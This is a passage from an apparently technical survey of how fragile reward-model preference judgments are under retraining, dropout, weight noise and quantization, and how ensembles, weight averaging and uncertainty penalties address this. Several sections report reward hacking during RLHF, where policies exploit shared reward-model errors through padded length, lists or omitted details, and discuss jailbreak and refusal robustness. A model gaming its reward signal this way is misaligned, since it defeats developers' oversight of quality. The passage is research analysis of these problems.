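Retraining with different seeds avoids these approximations. Each copy takes a full training run, but the same copies can be used to check every judgment. With few copies, the share that reverse a judgment is only a rough estimate. If 14% of all possible runs would reverse a judgment, ten copies give an estimate with a standard error of 11 percentage points.

Adversarial weight perturbation searches directly for a reversal. In *Rashomon Capacity*, Hsu and Calmon start from a trained classifier and choose one case and one category. They adjust the weights step by step to raise the probability of that category, and stop when the model's loss exceeds the tolerance. They repeat the search for every other category. With a reward model, a researcher would push the margin towards the opposite sign and check whether it crossed zero before the loss exceeded the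 tolerance.

Hsu and Calmon summarise the range of predictions with Rashomon capacity, defined as 2 to the power C. C is the most information, in bits, that a single answer drawn from a model's predicted probabilities could give about which model was in use. With two possible answers, the capacity runs from 1, when all the models give the same probability, to 2, when one model is certain of one answer and another is certain of the other. They prove that at most c models are needed to determine the capacity for a case with c possible answers. For a pair of responses, the models that give A the highest and lowest probabilities are enough.

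If those two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the capacity is 1.02, and if they are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.44. The models disagree about the better response in both cases, but the capacity is higher when they disagree more strongly. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that large differences between predictions can produce values that look small.

On four datasets, this search found higher capacities than training 100 networks from different starting weights did. But it is slow because it has to start again for every case. It can also succeed too easily, by building a contrived model that ordinary training would never produce. Researchers who used it on reward models would therefore need to record how far the weights had moved, or how much the loss had risen, when the judgment flipped.

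Monte Carlo dropout disables units at random instead of searching for a change that flips the judgment. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to keep the network from relying too much on any one unit, but the Monte Carlo version leaves it on afterwards. To count flips, a researcher must disable the same units when scoring both responses in each round. Otherwise the two scores come from different models, and a shift that affects all of one model's scores equally no longer cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

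A common variant, Gaussian dropout, multiplies values by random factors that average 1, rather than switching units off. Suppose the factors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and apply to the last step before the score. If a margin of 0.4 is the sum of 100 contributions of 0.004, its standard deviation will be only 0.004, and it will almost never flip. If the same margin is the sum of two contributions, +2.4 and −2.0, its standard deviation will be 0.31, and it will flip 10% of the time. Dropout thus identifies judgments that depend on a few large, opposing contributions.

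The original method counts every damaged model, including those that perform badly, but *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* keeps only models whose loss stays within a tolerance. It also derives how much dropout can be applied while staying within that tolerance. The upper bound it proves on the rise in loss grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a dropout rate that is safe in a shallow network may not be safe in a deep one.

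The paper compares retraining, adversarial perturbation and Gaussian dropout on six small datasets, using networks with one hidden layer. Dropout produced each new model 29 to 306 times faster than retraining. On the four datasets where the researchers also timed adversarial perturbation, dropout was between 1,100 and 5,300 times faster. At the same tolerance, dropout mostly revealed more disagreement than retraining and less than adversarial perturbation. Its advantage over retraining may not carry over to large networks, where dropout can be limited to models close to the trained one. The researchers suggest retraining a few times and then applying dropout to each retrained model.

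Laplace methods need no sampling, but they do need H, a table that would have a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) made H smaller by fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They applied the Laplace approximation only to the added weights. Even for these, the usual version of the approximation stores H in compressed form. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, describes a version that represents H as a product of much smaller tables.

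Yang and colleagues tested this on a 70-million-weight reward model trained on the choices of a 7-billion-weight model. For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model wrote 12,500 responses. When the small reward model picked the best of n responses by score alone, the quality of its picks, as measured by the larger model, eventually fell as n grew. Subtracting a multiple of each score's variance reduced this problem, which is evidence that the variances carry useful information about a reward model's errors. Yang and colleagues did not count flips, so the result does not show how well the variances predict them.

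Anyone who adapted the method to judgments would need the variance of the margin, not just of each score:

variance of margin = variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 × their covariance

Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 1 and the margin is 0.4. If the two scores vary independently, the flip probability is 39%. If their correlation is 0.98, the probability is 2%. Ignoring the covariance could make a reward model's judgments look far more fragile than they are.

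Researchers can either draw weights from the bell curve and run the altered models, or use the straight-line formula for the margin. Drawing weights tends to produce models that fit even their training data badly. Roy and colleagues trace this to directions that the straight-line formula treats as harmless. The bell curve is very wide in those directions, and moving far along them changes the real network's output. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) still describes the underfitting as severe. The formula is therefore the safer choice for measuring flips, unless researchers discard sampled models that lose accuracy.

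The four methods compare as follows.

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A full training run per copy, shared by all judgments | Reversals that occur in few runs |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | A separate search for each judgment | Models far from the trained one; it may also find contrived reversals |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Repeated scoring, with an accuracy check for each pattern | Models far from the trained one, and changes that dropping units cannot imitate |
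| Laplace approximation | Curvature over the training data, then a gradient for each response | Models far from the trained one, and any change to weights left out of H |

### When rescaling changes the answer

A more basic problem with raw distances in weight space is that networks with different weights can give the same output for every input. Many networks contain units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of such units by 5 and dividing all the weights coming out by 5 leaves the network's output unchanged, because the two changes cancel exactly. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that this rescaling changes both the gradient and the curvature of the loss.

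Dinh and colleagues challenged the idea that networks work better on new data when the loss around them is flat, meaning it stays low as the weights change. By rescaling the weights, they could make the loss around a trained network as sharply curved as they liked without changing its predictions. If a measure of flatness can change while the network's behaviour stays the same, it cannot by itself explain that behaviour.

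The gradient of a margin changes in the same way. Suppose that for Judgment 1, the first layer's part of g has length 12 and the second layer's part has length 16. Then ‖g‖ = √(12² + 16²) = 20, and the flip probability is 2%. The rescaling leaves every score unchanged, but it shrinks the first part to 2.4 and increases the second to 80. ‖g‖ is then about 80, and the flip probability is 31%, the same as for Judgment 2.

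The rescaling can also change how judgments rank within one model. A judgment whose gradient has parts of 16 and 12 starts with the same gradient length as Judgment 1, which is 20, but after the rescaling its length is 60 and Judgment 1's is 80. LoRA allows the same kind of rescaling because it builds each change to the model as a product of two matrices, and doubling one while halving the other leaves the product unchanged.

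One remedy is to make the noise proportional to the weights. In their noise test, Ono and colleagues gave each block of weights noise equal to a tenth of the block's typical weight. If a layer's weights grow fivefold, its noise grows fivefold and its part of the gradient shrinks fivefold, so the effect on the margin stays the same. Their output-layer distance has no such correction, so doubling every internal state and halving the output weights would halve the distance for every judgment without changing the ranking.

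Scaling by layer does not correct for rescaling the weights into and out of a single unit. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) drew this distinction for measures of flatness in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*. Multiplying a layer's curvature by the squared length of its weights gives a number that stays the same when whole layers are rescaled, but generally changes when single units are. To handle single units, they defined another measure that combines each unit's own weights with the curvature around them.

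*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) presents a measure for a single layer that is unchanged by both kinds of rescaling. In tests on small image classifiers, one form of this measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the gap between training and test error before any rescaling. When the networks were rescaled by random factors between 5 and 25, that correlation did not change, while the correlation for plain curvature became very weak. All these measures describe the loss over a whole dataset, so they cannot rank individual judgments, but the same corrections apply to the gradient of a margin.

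Multiplying each weight by its own random factor covers both cases. The effect on the margin then depends on each weight times its entry in g, and rescaling leaves that product unchanged. Rescaling also doesn't change the effect of switching off whole units, since a missing unit contributes nothing whatever the size of its weights. However, proportional noise hardly moves weights near zero, so it cannot reveal a judgment that would flip if one of them grew.

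If H came from the data alone, the Laplace approximation would need no correction, because rescaling the weights changes g and H in ways that cancel in gᵀH⁻¹g. But the prior term in H adds the same λ for every weight, whatever its scale, so the changes no longer cancel. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that such inconsistencies disappear if every part of the calculation is transformed along with the weights, which standard software does not do automatically. Roy and colleagues propose replacing the single bell curve with many small random steps and recomputing the curvature after each. Retraining avoids the problem because it compares the judgments of finished models without measuring the distance between their weights.

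## How much do reward models trained on the same data disagree?

Eisenstein and colleagues trained enough reward models to compare the finished models' judgments directly. For each task and model size, they trained 25 models by combining five pretraining seeds with five seeds for fine-tuning, the last stage, in which a model learns from preferences. The pretraining seed determined both a model's random starting weights and which web text it was trained on, since no run got through the whole collection.

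### One judgment in five

The models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion weights. One set scored summaries of Reddit posts, another scored an assistant's replies, and a third judged whether summaries of news articles were faithful to the originals. In all nine combinations of task and size, accuracy on held-out data varied little from seed to seed, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

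Eisenstein and colleagues then gave the models new responses from a language model and recorded how often two reward models picked the same one as best. When there are only two responses, any disagreement about which is best is a flip. The flip rates for the two tasks with preference data were as follows.

| Task | Weights | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed, different fine-tuning seeds |
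|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 18.9% | 9.6% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 22.0% | 11.4% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 21.9% | 14.1% |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 19.5% | 11.5% |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 19.0% | 12.6% |
| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 18.8% | 14.0% |

Developers who repeat only the last stage of training would miss part of this disagreement, though a smaller share of it in larger models. At 220 million weights, copies with the same pretraining seed disagreed 51% to 59% as often as copies with different pretraining seeds. At 3 billion weights, they disagreed 64% to 74% as often. The larger models were more accurate but did not agree with one another more. This gives some reason to doubt that size alone removes the disagreement, although the evidence is limited to three sizes of one design.

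The flip rates are still well below what independent errors would produce. If two models were each right on 69.2% of pairs and made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 2 × 0.308 × 0.692, or about 43% of pairs. The largest assistant models disagreed on 18.8%. The comparison is rough, because the accuracy figures and the flip rates come from different pairs, but it suggests that reward models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes. Some of these apparent mistakes are probably pairs where the labeller made an unusual choice.

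An average flip rate of 19% could arise in very different ways. Every judgment might be slightly fragile, with about one model in ten dissenting on each pair. Or 38% of judgments might be equally likely to go either way, while the rest never flip. Fragility would be much more useful for deciding what to review in the second case, because it would single out a minority of judgments.

### Choosing the best of many

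Disagreement matters more when a reward model has to pick one response from a large pool. With 16 responses, any two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time, for both tasks and at every size. Among the largest models, agreement was 40% on summaries and 44% on assistant replies. With 64 summaries, it fell to 26%. These rates are still well above chance, which would be about 6% with 16 responses and under 2% with 64. Agreement probably fell because a larger pool contains more good responses with nearly equal scores, so a small shift in the margins can change the winner.

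However, the reward models disagreed much less about which responses were good than about which one was best. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models with other pretraining seeds gave the same picks an average of 2.35, so the improvement by their scores was about three-quarters of the improvement by the first model's scores. For assistant replies, with 32 to choose from, the fraction was about four-fifths.

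Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether reward models disagree more as RLHF changes the language model. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the language model and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings grew less alike over time, especially when the penalty for drifting from the initial model was low. Reward models with different pretraining seeds also agreed less than those that shared one. A developer who measured fragility only on the original preference data would therefore probably underestimate it for the responses the reward model scores during RLHF.

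### What ensembles repair

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and tried several ways of combining the scores. A plain average usually did about as well as any. They judged the results with a larger reward model. When a single 3-billion-weight reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its pick beat an ordinary summary from the same language model 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five such reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared a pretraining seed and to 90.0% when each had its own.

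In RLHF, using different pretraining seeds made little difference unless the language model could drift far from its starting point. With the smallest reward models and a strong penalty on drifting (λ = 0.3), the judge gave the trained assistants average scores of 0.64 for a single reward model, 0.67 for an ensemble with a shared pretraining seed and 0.68 for an ensemble with different pretraining seeds. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.025), the scores were −0.35, 0.04 and 1.22.

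The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest models with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those data. PaLM 2's judgments also favoured the ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking than the first judge had. Any study that uses one reward model to check another trained on the same preferences may likewise miss some reward hacking.

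### Errors that every copy shares

The shift towards lists was one of five habits that all the reward models in an ensemble rewarded. Assistants trained to summarise Reddit posts began writing summaries twice as long, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post also doubled. The labellers who produced the preference data had only slightly preferred longer summaries and copied text. Assistants trained for faithfulness instead wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because including fewer details reduces the chance of error.

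Longer summaries fit D'Amour and colleagues' account of a structural failure. The preference data weakly favoured longer summaries, every model learned this preference, and optimisation then pushed length far beyond anything in the data. Lists are harder to explain because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies. Perhaps the models learned to reward something that lists tend to contain.

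Eisenstein and colleagues suggest why ensembles miss such errors. Ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between two answers, but they underestimate it for inputs far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. RLHF pushes the language model to produce such inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues say Monte Carlo dropout may have the same weakness, though they did not test it. If they are right, the judgments that do the most damage during training could look stable under every method that compares a reward model with closely related models.

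### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

An ensemble of ten reward models takes ten times as much computation to run as one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this by averaging the models' weights into a single reward model. They fine-tuned several copies of one pretrained language model on the same preferences, varying the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate, and in some experiments starting from different checkpoints of an earlier stage of training. The averaged model takes no more computation to run than any one of the copies.

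It is surprising that this works, because the average of two good networks is often a bad one. It depends on a property called linear mode connectivity. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two fine-tuned models, and let t run from 0 to 1. Along the straight line

(1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

accuracy never falls below the corresponding mixture of the two models' accuracies. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this for reward models on comparisons of summaries unlike those in the training data. It holds because the shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned weights in the same region. Networks trained from scratch generally lack the property, even when they begin with the same random weights.

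If two such models disagree about a pair, with margins of 0.5 and −0.2, the margin must pass through zero somewhere on the line between them, because it changes continuously. Accuracy stays high along the whole line, so the flip happens inside a connected region of good models. When copies share their pretraining, small changes to the weights and retraining with a new seed may therefore explore much the same region of weight space. That gives some reason to expect small weight changes, which take less compute than retraining, to find the flips that a new fine-tuning seed would produce. This reasoning doesn't extend to flips from a new pretraining seed.

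If the weights are close together, the averaged model's margin is roughly the average of the two margins, here 0.15, so weight averaging resolves the disagreement much as an ensemble would. The methods differ on mislabelled pairs, where Ramé and colleagues found that ensembles retain what each model has memorised. Averaging the weights weakens this memorisation, because each run stores it differently, and keeps what the runs have in common.

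They tested the method by training language models to summarise. The model trained against the weight-averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to the AI labeller that had also supplied the preferences. Averaging more reward models delayed the point at which reward hacking began to lower quality. But the method can only combine models that share pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results from models with different pretraining. Averaging also keeps whatever the reward models have in common, including any shared bias toward length.

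### Ten models that share almost everything

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the scores that ten reward models assigned to identical responses had variances of 3 to 14, but the models were much less independent than that spread suggests. The researchers first trained one complete reward model with about 2 billion weights. They then froze everything except the output layer, added nine more output layers, and trained all ten together for another half pass through the data. Each model therefore had only 2,048 weights of its own. All ten used the same internal representation of a response and differed only in how they converted it into a score.

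A revised version of the study, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, gives figures for margins as well as raw scores. These figures come from four groups of prompts in RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

| Prompts | Mean variance of the preferred response's score | Mean variance of the margin | Median variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
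| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Harder chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The raw scores vary by similar amounts in all four groups, but the margins do not. On reasoning prompts, almost all the variation disappears when one score is subtracted from the other, as we would expect if the output layers differed mainly by a free constant. If the two scores in a pair varied independently and by equal amounts, the variance of the margin would be twice that of a single score, or 9.42 for reasoning. It is actually 0.09, which implies a correlation of about 0.99 between the two scores. For chat, the implied correlation is about 0.72.

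How often a judgment flips depends on its average margin as well as on these variances. If margins follow a bell curve, a chat judgment with an average margin of 1 and the median variance of 1.38 would flip in about 20% of output layers. A reasoning judgment with the same margin and a variance of 0.01 would practically never flip. But the two responses to a reasoning prompt may differ by only a step or two, in which case the margin could also be small. With a margin of 0.1 and the same variance of 0.01, the flip rate would be 16%. Low variance alone therefore doesn't show that judgments on reasoning prompts are stable.

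The training data may not have caused all of the spread either, because some of the differences between the ten output layers could be left over from their random starting weights, in directions that training barely changed. The optimiser changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in a single step. Over 2,060 steps, at a rate that started at 0.00001 and declined, a weight could move by about 0.01. Random starting weights in a layer of this size are typically at least that large.

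### Training that discounts uncertain scores

Even if the variances are imperfect, they may help developers train language models more safely. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* proposes multiplying the penalty on drifting by the variance of the score, so that training maximises

score − σ² × (drift from the starting model)

where σ² is the variance across the output layers. Drifting towards a response whose score has a variance of 4 then costs four times as much as drifting towards one with a variance of 1. The researchers trained a small language model, GPT-2, 80 times with this method and 80 times with the ordinary one, using a larger reward model as the judge. Ordinary training left the model worse than it had started in 29% of runs, and the new method did so in 5%. Average quality was about the same. The paper's other comparisons used chatbots that gave a range of possible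 scores for a text's style, and counted the midpoint of the range as the truth. They test the method against artificial noise and say little about real errors in a reward model.

Banerjee and colleagues moved the variance from the penalty to the score itself:

adjusted score = (score − baseline) / σ²

The baseline is an average score that gives more weight to scores with low variance. If errors in the scores follow a bell curve and each change to the language model is small, scaling by the full table of variances and covariances provably minimises the chance of making the model worse. The method used in practice only approximates this, because it ignores covariances, keeps the usual penalty on drifting, and makes larger changes than the proof allows.

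The adjusted score still worked well in their tests. They attached 20 output layers to a reward model with about a billion weights and this time trained the shared part too. Ordinary training of a 7-billion-weight language model left it worse than the starting model in 28% of cases when they allowed little drift and in 64% when they allowed the most. Training with the adjusted score did so in 7% and 5%. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the score, which had helped in the best-of-n experiment by Yang and colleagues, made almost no difference here. With only five output layers to estimate the variance, the adjusted score still did better than ordinary training, at 22% and 15%. In a simulation with three, poor estimates made the results worse than ignoring uncertainty.

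These results are good evidence that disagreement between output layers carries information about a reward model's errors. The gain might be smaller with a better reward model, because the individual output layers were right on only 58.6% of held-out pairs, which left many errors to avoid. Both methods use the variance of raw scores, which includes the free constant, so training may treat scores as unreliable even where the output layers agree on every judgment. Measuring the variance of margins would avoid this.

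### Steady averages, unsteady parts

A stable overall score can also hide changes in what a reward model is good at. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (*ActiveUltraFeedback*, 2026) studied how to choose the response pairs most worth labelling, and checked how much their results depended on chance. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight reward model with five different seeds, then five more times with the same seed, and tested each copy on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder version of the test. Runs with the same seed still produce different weights because the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently each time. The standard deviations, in percentage points, were as follows.

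| Part of the test | Five seeds | One seed, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Focus | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Precise instructions | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Overall | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The Ties prompts have several correct answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any. Scores on this part varied more than six times as much as the overall score. Ties is the smallest part of the test, so each changed answer affects its score more. But the repeated runs used the same prompts and varied by only 0.8 points, so the seed caused most of the variation. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that a reward model's ability to resolve subtle differences is highly sensitive to its random start.

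The overall score varied less than any of its parts, as averages usually do. If the six parts had varied independently, we would expect their average to have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The actual figure was 1.1, so gains in one part may have partly offset losses in another.

The seed that Melikidze and colleagues chose for the repeated runs had an overall score within a point of the average for the five seeds, but it scored 9 points above average on Safety and 5 points below on Focus, which tests whether a model recognises relevant, good-quality answers. A gap of 9 points is surprisingly large given a standard deviation of 3.6, so the five seeds may understate the real spread, or something else in the set-up may have differed. A developer who compared only overall scores would have missed the difference on Safety.

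None of these figures counts flips. Differences in accuracy give only a minimum for the number of judgments that changed.

### Flips without any change in the weights

Some flips have nothing to do with training. The same reward model can give slightly different scores to the same response depending on the batch size, which is the number of responses it processes at once. Computers round the result of each calculation, and a different batch size can change the order of the calculations and thus the rounding. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who ran one model on the same preference data with batch sizes of one, two and three and got accuracies of 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0%.

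Rounding was not the main cause of that jump. The model scored how costly a response was rather than its general quality, and its accuracy was below chance from the start. The average margin was close to zero, so small changes in the scores could reverse many judgments. The user had also put the conversations in the wrong format for the model. With the correct format and two fixes to how the software prepared the text, accuracy stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% for batch sizes from 1 to 20.

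A much better reward model's accuracy on 985 pairs rose from 76.4% with a batch size of 1 to 77.6% with a batch size of 20, a net change of 11 judgments. Interconnects suggests that better models should be less sensitive to this noise because their margins are larger. These runs do not support that, since an older model with an average margin less than a third as large had a net change of 10 judgments. But this is a weak test, because the net figures leave out any flips that cancelled out. Interconnects concludes that an error of 1% to 3% is unavoidable in most results of this kind.

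Software faults can change scores more than rounding does. In one case, Interconnects put five identical copies of a text into a batch, and the model's scores ranged from −2.74 to −1.98. That difference of 0.76 would be larger than many real margins. Anyone who measures fragility should therefore score every pair several times with unchanged weights, at different batch sizes, to find the background flip rate, and count only the flips in excess of it. Ordinary rounding would explain only a small part of the 10% to 22% flip rates that Eisenstein and colleagues found, but it would matter much more in an experiment with very small changes to the weights.

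Quantization lies between rounding noise and a deliberate change to the weights. Developers often save memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to the nearest of a limited set of values. Suppose the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and a developer stores them with 4 bits, which allows 16 evenly spaced values. The rounding errors then have a standard deviation of about 0.004. If they behave like independent noise, then by the first-order formula about 10% of judgments like Judgment 2 (a margin of 0.4 and a gradient length of 80) would flip, and practically none like Judgment 1, whose gradient length is 20. With 8 bits, neither kind would flip. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and real quantization methods choose the spacing more cleverly. But a developer who has already made a compressed copy of a reward model can compare its judgments with the original's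 without training anything.

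## Are value judgments more fragile than other judgments?

Developers build a reward model from a language model, and their choice of language model affects which values the reward model scores highly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma and six on Meta's Llama.

### Love or freedom

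Exhaustive token search starts with a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process, and Llama and Gemma share about 85,500 of them. The search finds the exact highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, without depending on which answers a language model writes. The scores also rank any two tokens against each other as responses, so one question yields over three billion judgments.

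In an earlier study, some of the same researchers noticed that a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom". To find out whether the pattern was general, Christian and colleagues had the ten reward models score words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words like "friends" and "love". The researchers asked for the best thing in 27 wordings and for the worst thing in another 27.

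Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did as answers to "the best thing", while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for "the worst thing", whereas a model that simply gave high scores to certain words would rank them highly in both cases. Some results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, look more like that kind of general preference for certain words. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did for both the best thing and the worst.

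The differences are relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both Gemma-based and Llama-based models. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the language models themselves. If p is the probability that Gemma gives to a token as the answer and q is the probability that Llama gives to it, their measure is

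½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The difference in log probabilities alone would give too much weight to tokens that neither model is likely to produce, so the measure multiplies it by the token's average probability. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 50%, the measure is 0.3 × 1.61, or 0.48. For a meaningless fragment with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion, the log probabilities differ by 6.9, but the measure is close to zero. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that Christian and colleagues tried, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

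### How long the difference lasts

The public reward models differ in ways other than their base model, including size. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion weights, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a 2-billion-weight Gemma and a 3-billion-weight Llama, with the same preference data and settings. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and ran the full token search on each.

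When the two models were trained on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them was widest at the first saved copy, narrowed over the next few, and levelled off well before training ended. The Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" rose, as did the Llama-based model's scores for communion words such as "families", but neither model caught up with the other.

The saved copies also show how many judgments were still changing. At step 4,000 of 9,578, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with the final ordering of tokens was about 0.75 for the Llama-based model and 0.85 for the Gemma-based one. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 12.5% of the Llama-based model's judgments between tokens and about 7.5% of the Gemma-based model's flipped during the rest of training. Most of these tokens have nothing to do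 with values, so the figures describe one-word answers in general.

The Llama and Gemma models grew more alike as their training sets increased from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference. It mattered little which of two collections the pairs came from. However, a third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and it still differed from both of the others after 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a training method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may also have preserved the model's biases.

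Christian and colleagues kept the random seeds fixed, so their experiments do not measure how much a different seed would have changed the rankings. The difference is still unlikely to be an accident of one seed, because it appeared in public reward models, in the language models they were built on and in training runs with different data.

### Stable under which change?

Suppose a developer retrains a Llama-based reward model with twenty new seeds, and "Freedom" beats "Love" every time. These runs would show that the preference data and the starting model together determine the judgment, not that the data alone does. The same data could produce the opposite judgment in a Gemma-based model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results with different pretraining seeds suggest that even two starting models of the same design can lead to different judgments.

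A claim that a judgment is stable is incomplete unless it names the change the judgment survived. This is especially important if a reward model is said to hold a judgment when the judgment survives harmless weight changes. Noise, dropout and new fine-tuning seeds all keep the same starting model, so they cannot show whether the reward model learned a judgment from people's preferences or inherited it from the starting model.

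Changing the text is a different test from changing the weights. In *Right vs. Right* (2024), leading chatbots chose between two defensible actions in moral dilemmas, such as telling the truth or staying loyal. When the researchers asked for the choice in four different ways, the answers agreed only 60% to 80% of the time, although the weights stayed the same. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests reward models under altered scenarios and reports that nearly all of them are at high risk of failing on safety prompts. For some models, the measured risk was several times higher on one public set of safety prompts than on another, so a single fragility figure would be too coarse even for safety judgments alone.

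### Refusals under noise

The most direct comparisons of values and abilities under weight changes come from chat models, which write responses instead of scoring them. The value-related behaviour in these comparisons is usually refusing to help with a harmful request. In a 2026 preprint, Badkur and Dak added random noise to the weights of the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested refusals and four kinds of ability. At a noise level of 0.2, the model kept 82.2% of its original score for following precise instructions but only 45.1% of its score on school mathematics. Refusals varied far more than abilities from one noise draw to the next, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 67.6%, compared with less than 13% for the abilities.

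The coefficient of variation depends heavily on the mean, so this gap is weaker evidence than it looks that refusals are more fragile. If noisy copies refuse 10% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, the coefficient is 68%. If they solve 60% of problems with the same standard deviation, it is 11%. With only five noise draws, a coefficient of 67.6% would have a standard error of roughly 30 points, putting it less than two standard errors from 13%. Fragility, as this reference uses the term, also requires that the model still perform about as well as before. A chat model that has lost over half its ability at mathematics does not, so flips at that noise level would not count.

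Earlier work suggests another reason for the large spread. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models in random directions and tested them on 80 harmful requests. Refusals stayed about as frequent up to a certain distance and then dropped sharply. Near that distance, some noisy copies would refuse almost everything and others almost nothing. If 69% of copies refused every request and the rest refused none, the coefficient of variation would be about 67%. Badkur and Dak's result could therefore come from noise that moved the weights close to that distance, even if refusals are very stable under smaller changes.

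In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found little sign that refusals are generally more fragile than other behaviour. They moved the weights of three chat models in random directions. In the Llama and Qwen models, refusals held up over about the same distance as general knowledge, while coding failed at a shorter distance. The Qwen model's refusals did not change up to a distance of 0.001, and its scores for mathematics and general knowledge did not change up to 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.45 at a distance of 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. In the third model, a Mistral model, refusals were less robust than general knowledge.

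Refusals can be as robust to random noise as the model's other abilities and still be the first to fail under training aimed at them. Ten steps of training on harmful examples made refusals collapse quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived. When Chen and colleagues instead searched for the most damaging direction, even the smallest step they tried in that direction destroyed every ability along with the refusals.

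Peng and colleagues also found that slightly changing a chat model's weights made many jailbreaks fail, while ordinary refusals survived similar changes. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. Here the fragile response, answering the request, was the wrong one, which fits the proposal to review fragile judgments. But attackers often tune jailbreaks to one exact set of weights, which makes these prompts unusually easy to disrupt.

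How researchers score a behaviour affects how stable it looks. Peng and colleagues saw abilities decline gradually, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a measure based on the probabilities of answers. If researchers count only whether each answer is right, performance stays flat and then collapses. A reward model can be measured both ways, since its margin can shrink steadily while its judgment stays the same until the margin crosses zero. Chen and colleagues also found that performance on easier tasks tends to withstand more noise, so a difference between refusals and coding may partly be a difference in difficulty.

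### An early test with dropout

Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, tested preferences directly, using Monte Carlo dropout to make 50 altered copies of each of 19 language models. A prompt listed three options worth 5, 10 and 20 points, and the researchers measured how likely the model was to call each one "best" or "worst". They varied the labels and their order. "Value" in this study means points, not moral values.

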